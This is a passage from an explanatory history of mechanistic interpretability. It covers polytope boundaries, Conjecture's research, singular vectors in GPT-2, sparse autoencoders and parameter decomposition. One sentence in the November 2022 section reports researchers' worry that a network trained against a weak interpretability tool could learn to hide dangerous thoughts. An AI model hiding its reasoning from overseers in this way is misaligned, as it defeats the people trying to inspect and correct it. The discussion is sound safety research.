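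Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) ran the most direct test of boundary density in a language model in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*. In a similar experiment on GPT-2 Large, they compared spline codes at every step and calculated density by dividing the number of flipped neurons by the distance moved. Density jumped moderately where the output changed sharply, fairly consistently across layers. It did not jump for prompts whose output changed steadily. This supports the prediction and avoids the endpoint problem, although the evidence comes from example prompts, not a large sample.

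Shinkle and Heimersheim also tested which parts of the model cause the flat stretches, or plateaus. Holding the MLP outputs fixed eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect. The plateaus also remained in the version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and colleagues had removed LayerNorm. The MLPs therefore seem to produce most of this behaviour, and polytopes can describe MLPs, though not attention.

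### Where a direction stops working

If dense polytope boundaries mark where a direction's meaning changes, then scaling an image's activation vector across them should tend to change the class the model assigns to the image. Black and colleagues tested this by scaling the activations in inception3a for two images and plotting boundary density alongside the class scores.

The density of boundaries peaked about halfway between the original activation and the origin. The team found this shell of dense boundaries in every direction they tried, including directions made of random noise, but not in an untrained network. As they scaled activations up, the vectors crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class still changed often. Black and colleagues therefore said the results only partly supported the prediction. Boundaries seemed to mark how far they could scale an activation down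 before its direction lost its meaning, but not how far they could scale it up.

The geometry explains the result for large activations. A network has a finite number of polytopes, so a vector that keeps growing in one direction eventually enters a polytope that it never leaves. Within that polytope, each class score is a straight-line function of the scale. Two of these lines can still cross, as they did in the two-neuron example, so the class can change well past the last boundary. Boundary density therefore doesn't reliably predict class changes in cases like the scaled-up cougar example that motivated the prediction.

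The cause of the shell is less clear. Black and colleagues suspected it is related to the fact that most of a high-dimensional sphere's volume lies near its surface. But the same geometry applies in an untrained network, which had no shell, so training must contribute something. The untrained network was a poor control, though, because different inputs converged on the same output and its predicted class never changed. The team thought this might be a quirk of their version of InceptionV1. The shell also surrounds the origin in noise directions, so it can't be used to distinguish meaningful directions from arbitrary ones.

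Directions do seem to affect where the larger regions in language models end. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations towards a chosen direction and recorded the angle at which the effect on later layers passed a threshold. They obtained directions for concepts such as gender and wealth by comparing average activations on matched sentences. They then compared pushes along these directions with pushes along mixtures of two, and fitted the results to

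(r/r₀)ᵖ + (s/s₀)ᵖ = 1

where r and s are the parts of the push along each direction, and r₀ and s₀ are the pushes needed along each direction alone. If p is 2, mixtures have no disadvantage once the two directions are put on the same scale. If p is larger, a mixture needs a stronger push.

The median p was 2.30 for concept directions and 2.02 for random ones. At 2.30, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% stronger than either direction alone, so sensitivity to pure directions is only slightly greater. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found this pattern in all six language models they tested. They argue that the true value of p is probably higher because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy model with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they rotated away from those features. The finding suggests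 regions and directions are complementary, since a region's edge depends partly on which directions carry features.

### One label per point

A commenter on the forum asked how polytopes would help separate "duck" from "sunny day" in a photograph of a duck on a sunny day. If features are directions, the network can represent the combination by adding two vectors. Clustering gives each point a single label, so this photograph would belong to a "duck on a sunny day" cluster with no built-in connection to ducks in the rain or beaches in the sun. Representing every combination of 20 features that can each be present or absent would take 20 directions but 2²⁰ clusters, about a million.

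Black and colleagues acknowledged that clustering finds a large set of features of which only one can be active at a time (k = 1), and said they would ideally allow more. But they thought clustering was somewhat justified, because if every combination of features interacts differently with the network's thresholds, each behaves like a feature of its own. In a reply on the forum, the team added that a cluster can have one meaning at one level of abstraction and still combine several features at a lower level.

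As a remedy, they proposed looking for directions in the space of spline codes. Photographs of sunny days might usually put certain neurons, spread over several layers, in the same state. A direction in code space could represent that shared pathway, and an investigator could then describe the duck photograph by adding the "duck" and "sunny day" pathways. This works only if the pathways don't interact. If a neuron is on in one pathway and off in the other, their sum does not describe a possible state of the network. The team strongly expected such interactions and was not sure how to get around them.

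Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, approached the problem by combining regions with local directions. Their method approximates an activation vector as

x ≈ μ + Wz

where μ is the centre of a region, the columns of W are ten directions specific to that region, and z records how far x lies along each of them. They trained versions with up to 32,000 regions on the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One region covered film and television genres, and its local directions separated fantasy, television series and detective stories. Many themes extended over several regions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% had at least one region with the same theme among their three nearest neighbours.

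Shafran and colleagues also measured the share of each decomposition, weighted by size, that people or a language model could interpret. The average was 0.96 for their method and 0.29 for sparse autoencoders, but the criteria differed. They counted an autoencoder feature as interpretable if an existing description of it matched the text, and a local offset as interpretable if the activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept that distant points in the region lacked. The pattern required for local offsets is close to what Nanda had found unsurprising.

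Their intervention tests are better evidence because they checked whether changing part of a representation changed the model's answer in the intended way. On facts about which continent something belongs to, the method scored 85.7% in Gemma, compared with 71.7% for sparse autoencoders. It did equally well using only the centres of regions. But on a task that requires tracking the correct answer's position in a multiple-choice list, using only the centres reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%. So a single region label was enough for some facts, but others also required the local directions.

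These regions are statistical clusters and lack the exact boundaries that polytopes have. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, criticise such clusters for lacking an exact geometric structure. They define a concept as the set of final activation vectors for which a language model gives one particular token the highest score. Each score has the form w·x + b, so choosing the highest score divides the space into convex polytopes, as in a max-affine spline. The token also labels its region, so nobody has to judge what the region means, although each vector still gets only one label. They note that current language models typically omit the bias b in this step. All the boundaries then pass through the origin, and Sharkey had said that polytopes are essentially directions in that case.

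## Conjecture's verdict on polytopes and its return to directions

Conjecture published a retrospective on 23 November 2022, two months after the polytope paper. In it, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) called the current practical utility of polytopes "negligible". Black had also worked on the polytope paper. They did not withdraw that paper's claims, and they still described polytopes as a potentially fundamental unit and as less polysemantic than neurons. But they measured progress in interpretability by "affordances", the concrete things a researcher can do after a result that were impossible before it. They thought the polytope lens had supplied none, although it might bring some closer.

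They also thought they had spent too long responding to feedback and polishing the paper, because they had overestimated how much polish would help them raise money and hadn't wanted to embarrass themselves. They planned to work in much shorter cycles and publish imperfect, "sometimes even stupid" results more often. The company's teams had already started working this way, and the interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the first six.

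Nanda agreed emphatically in the comments. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability was full of questions that a day's work could turn into a rough but useful blog post, and that academics have reasons not to publish such partial work, since their own paper loses value if a rival finishes first. He also broadly accepted the company's wider admission that its work had not yet reached the hard core of alignment. Another commenter, Alex Flint, was more doubtful about working quickly. Flint thought the people who had made real progress on alignment had done so by thinking about the problem for a long time, and asked how the team chose what to do in a two-week sprint.

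### What researchers were discussing in November 2022

A week before the retrospective, the interpretability team published *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022). It summarises conversations among some independent researchers and researchers at Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind. Nanda, Olah and others commented on it, but the team warned that it might not represent their views accurately, so it is better evidence of what Conjecture took from these conversations than of what the field believed.

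Superposition was the first topic. Researchers would count it as solved once they could list every feature a network represents, even the overlapping ones. They could then check a rule against the whole list, an ambition that Anthropic's researchers called enumerative safety. Elhage and colleagues had proposed three routes:

- train models that have no superposition;
- take an ordinary model and search for a set of directions larger than the number of dimensions, with few active at once;
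- change the model just enough to make that search easier.

The team did not expect this to be enough. Vectors that point the same way but differ in length might have different meanings in a network, which is the general form of the cougar problem. An investigator who looked only at directions could then mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

Researchers also disagreed about how far networks consist of identifiable features and circuits, rather than a compressed mass of correlations that no human concepts fit. Most expected large transformers to fall somewhere between these extremes, but the disagreement affects what people work on. Someone who expects a mass of correlations has less reason to look for individual features and more reason to build higher-level causal models of the network's behaviour.

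The team expected language models to take over some of the labelling of neurons and directions soon, and pointed out that an automatic label for a polysemantic neuron would be just as polysemantic. They also thought the field should demand stronger causal evidence than biology does, because researchers can switch off one neuron in an artificial network and run the network again, while biologists can rarely switch off one cell and repeat the experiment on the same animal.

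Many researchers worried about the effects of succeeding. Better theory might help developers build more capable models, and weak interpretability might help them oversell the safety of dangerous ones. If developers trained a network to look good under an interpretability tool that could not withstand such training, the network might learn to hide dangerous thoughts.

### Reading singular vectors as words

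Beren Millidge and Black published their work on singular vectors on 28 November, five days after the retrospective. The work treats directions as the better unit of analysis and looks for them in GPT-2's weights, whereas the polytope paper looked at activations.

The method relies on a convenient property of transformers. The running vector for each token has the same number of entries at every layer, and a final matrix, the de-embedding matrix, converts it into one score for each of about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Any other vector of that length can go through the same matrix, including one taken from the weights. The procedure has four steps:

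1. Choose a weight matrix M that reads from the running vector or writes to it.
2. Split M by singular value decomposition (SVD) into a sum, M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …
3. Take one of the vectors u or v, whichever kind has the length of the running vector, and multiply it by the de-embedding matrix.
4. Read off the tokens with the highest scores.

Each term in the sum multiplies the input's component along v by the singular value s and outputs the result along u. The v vectors are perpendicular to each other, as are the u vectors. The terms are ordered from largest s to smallest, so the first few v vectors are the directions on which the matrix acts most strongly.

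Millidge and Black applied this to the MLP weights and to each attention head's OV matrix, which determines what the head writes from the tokens it attends to. In one late head of GPT2-medium, the second vector gave words about writing, the next two about recordings, and the seventh about social media. The first vector usually gave only very common words. They also tested random matrices, a kind of control that the polytope clusters had lacked. The random matrices produced no such groups, so the de-embedding matrix alone does not make every direction look meaningful.

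In a quick, subjective assessment, Conjecture's researchers judged about 70–80% of the top 50 vectors in the later blocks highly interpretable. They labelled 960 MLP directions by hand in about six hours, or one every 22 seconds, and accepted a direction if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They rejected clearly polysemantic directions and noted that such cases count against a pure version of the directions view.

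They then asked GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of every MLP weight matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check each label. The share of directions labeled as meaningful often rose from 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in late ones. GPT-3's labels did not become less meaningful further down the ranking as the hand labels had, which the pair called a major inconsistency. GPT-3 also tended to invent themes for meaningless lists. The rise with depth appears in both sets of labels and is more trustworthy than the percentages.

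The editing experiment comes closer to the affordances that the retrospective had asked for. To delete a direction, they subtracted its term from the matrix:

M_new = M − sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

They removed a "fire" vector from one head and gave the model a prompt that strongly called for the word "fire". The word's probability fell much more than when they removed the head's other vectors. Removing the "ice" vector raised the probability of "fire". But a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because many other heads and MLPs contribute to the same behaviour.

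### Two mathematical limits

A commenter objected that singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are close. For example, the singular vectors of the matrix with rows (2.01, 0) and (0, 1.99) lie along the two axes. Changing each entry by 0.01, to get rows (2, 0.01) and (0.01, 2), leaves the singular values at 2.01 and 1.99 but turns the vectors by 45 degrees. A tiny amount of noise in the weights can completely mix two directions, though the plane they span remains.

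How much this matters depends on how close GPT-2's singular values are. Millidge and Black described those of an OV matrix as declining steadily over its 64 usable dimensions. The commenter read the same plot as showing nearly all the values at about 10 or about 0. Another reader complained that the plot's scale hid how close the values were, and suspected that the first few were far larger than the rest. If many are nearly equal, the finding that a head deals with one broad theme is safer than any claim about its individual vectors, since a mixture of directions that fit the theme would still produce words that fit it.

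The other limit is that SVD returns only perpendicular directions, and at most as many as the matrix has dimensions, whereas features in superposition overlap and outnumber those dimensions. Suppose a matrix writes two equally strong features, one along (1, 0) and the other along (0.6, 0.8). SVD returns (0.89, 0.45), which lies halfway between them, and (0.45, −0.89), which points along their difference, so neither direction matches a feature. This may explain why the singular vectors of large MLP matrices, which have to serve many concepts, become uninterpretable around the hundredth.

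Millidge and Black thought their results were fairly strong support for the view that features are directions, at least in transformers. Every layer reads from and writes to the running vector through linear maps, and whatever a layer leaves alone passes through unchanged, which favors storing information linearly there. They acknowledged that this argument ignores LayerNorm, that a network must compute nonlinearly somewhere, and that their method would miss anything stored nonlinearly. Golden's linear maps, three years later, fit their picture, but each map holds for only one prompt, so the maps do not resolve the nonlinear part of the problem.

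### Learning more directions than dimensions

One reader of the singular-vector post asked whether the authors had tried sparse coding, which can find more directions than there are dimensions. Fifteen days later, Conjecture published an interim report on this approach by Sharkey, Dan Braun and Millidge, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x, computes a longer list of coefficients c, and rebuilds x from them:

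c = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dc

Each column of D is a learned direction of length 1, and the columns together are called the dictionary. The coefficients give the amount of each direction in x. Training minimises

(1/h) × ‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_J)

where h is the number of entries in x and J is the number of directions. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for every active coefficient and so pushes most of them to zero. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

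Low error would not show that the autoencoder had found the right directions, so the team tested it on artificial data whose features they knew. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, twice as many as there are dimensions. Each artificial activation combined about five of them on average, at random strengths between 0 and 1. They scored the learned dictionary by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true direction, this takes the cosine of the angle to the most similar learned one, and then averages the results:

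MMCS = (1/G) × Σ_g max_j cos(D_j, F_g)

where F₁ to F_G are the true directions. A perfect dictionary scores 1, while 512 random directions would score about 0.19.

The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely when α was between about 0.03 and 0.3, with dictionaries from the true size to eight times larger. This slightly surprised the team, since the autoencoder might have found a different set of directions that rebuilt the data equally well.

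The artificial data were an easier test than they appeared. The team had meant some features to occur together, but a commenter noticed that only their probabilities were related. Once those probabilities were fixed, the features occurred independently of one another. The team accepted this, and also agreed with readers that real networks probably have much more interference than two features per dimension would produce.

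### The unclear result on a language model

The team then trained autoencoders on the MLP activations of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. Nobody knows the true features of such a model, so they needed indirect signs that a dictionary was the right size. In the artificial data, units that never activated began to appear when the dictionary was too large or α too high, and the loss levelled off over the range of α that worked. Two correct dictionaries should also agree with each other, because there are many possible wrong dictionaries but only one right one.

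None of these signs was clear in the language model. Even with 102,400 directions, no units were permanently inactive and the loss showed no obvious peak. The similarity between dictionaries of different sizes never exceeded about 0.4, well above the roughly 0.14 expected from random directions but far from agreement. The team offered "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features. They compared this number with the 256 dimensions of the model's running vector, a ratio of 400 to 1, but the MLP layer they had studied has 1,024 neurons, for a ratio of 100 to 1. They feared that if such ratios held in large models, extracting the features could cost more than training the models.

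Sharkey later regretted giving the number, because many readers made too much of it despite the warnings. In a comment looking back on the interim report, he strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. He also regretted dividing the L1 penalty by J. This division meant that making the dictionary eight times larger cut the penalty on the same active features to an eighth, so α had to rise to compensate. The team had noticed that larger dictionaries needed a larger α. Much of this effect came from their own formula, but they had treated it as a complication of the method.

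*Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, presented a little more work from January and February 2023. This time they used a tiny language model, with 64 neurons in the MLP layer they studied, and the results looked much more like those from the artificial data. That June, other researchers reproduced the artificial-data experiment and released their code, because Conjecture's code was proprietary.

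### How much the interim report contributed

Two larger projects appeared in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues, whom Sharkey supervised, found that autoencoder directions in language models were on average easier to interpret than neurons or the output of other decomposition methods. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,000 features. Its autoencoders learned from 8 billion activation vectors, over 500 times the roughly 15 million Conjecture had used. This difference supports Sharkey's suspicion about training. OpenAI later trained autoencoders on GPT-4, so cost did not prevent their use on large models.

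Sharkey estimated that the interim report had saved this line of research between 0.1 and 4 months. He also thought it partly vindicated the policy of publishing quick, scrappy results, which he felt had been unduly criticized. The estimate is his own, but its small size is consistent with a comment under the report from a researcher at Anthropic, who said they were already training similar autoencoders. Conjecture's contribution was to show early and publicly that a very simple version worked on known features, though the field would have found the idea without it. The polytope paper took far longer to polish and had no comparable follow-up.

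### Sparse autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025, Sharkey was one of the method's critics. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025), he divided the field's history into waves. In the first, researchers documented what neurons respond to and ran into polysemanticity. In the second, which began with *Toy Models of Superposition*, they adopted sparse autoencoders. He thought the second wave had entered a crisis of its own, but he still expected real progress from it. He described the whole account as subjective.

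The L1 penalty makes autoencoders underestimate the values they reconstruct. Suppose an autoencoder with one direction has to reproduce the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its answer, x. The loss (2 − x)² + x is lowest at x = 1.5, so training pushes the answer toward 1.5 instead of 2. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several groups have proposed remedies.

The features that autoencoders find have other problems. A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one, and there is no obvious point at which the splitting should stop. A general feature may fail to activate on some inputs because a more specific one has absorbed its role. Sharkey listed both among the unsolved problems, along with features that need several dimensions and, above all, the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature.

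*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) identifies a case in which the training objective favours the wrong answer. In a simple example, there are two perpendicular features, each of strength 1, and an autoencoder that may use only one direction per input. If both features are present, a correct direction captures one and misses the other, for a squared error of 1, while a blended direction halfway between them captures both perfectly. If only one is present, the correct direction has no error and the blend has an error of 0.5. The blend therefore has the lower average error when the features occur together more than a third of the time. The paper shows the same effect in toy models that allow too few active directions, and finds similar patterns in autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Conjecture's artificial data could not have exposed this problem, because its features occurred independently.

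Practical tests have been disappointing too. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) cites evidence that autoencoders do worse than logistic-regression probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of a concept. Probes have the advantage of those labels, so autoencoders may still be useful for finding features no one thought to look for. But researchers would need to trust the features they find, and Heap and colleagues' results on random transformers, first published as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), weaken the case for doing so.

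In its 2022 survey, Conjecture expected non-linear representations to remain a barrier, and they are still an open question. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* discusses a weaker form of the directions view in which only some features are linear.

### From activations to parameters

Sharkey proposes decomposing the weights instead. Parameter decomposition writes all of a network's parameters as a sum of components, each of which should implement one mechanism. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, deleting it should leave the output unchanged on every input that doesn't use that fact. The method tries to make each component as simple as possible and to use as few of them as possible on any given input. A feature is then whatever property of the input activates a particular mechanism.

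This makes the network's computations more basic than its representations. The polytope lens was similar, since it also grouped inputs by what the network does to them. Thresholds matter again too, since Sharkey notes that a component can be deleted safely if it affects only neurons that stay off.

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) and tested it on three toy models. It needs a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings, problems they left for later work. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that such methods can recover known mechanisms in toy models, even when the mechanisms operate on features in superposition or do not line up with neurons, attention heads or layers.

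Adam Shai, who had earlier replicated the autoencoder experiment, doubted that the change was fundamental. He rewrote part of Sharkey's argument with "activation" in place of "parameter" and found that it read just as well. Sharkey replied that he had not claimed a new paradigm, and that the method would naturally resemble the work whose problems it was meant to solve.

The one substantive difference is that an autoencoder's dictionary can grow without limit, whereas components that must add up to a fixed set of parameters cannot be split indefinitely without becoming less useful as an explanation. Infinitely many decompositions still meet that requirement, including the SVD of a weight matrix. The case for parameter decomposition therefore depends on whether its tests for few and simple components pick out the mechanisms that a large network uses. In mid-2025, Sharkey thought the existing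 methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to show this.
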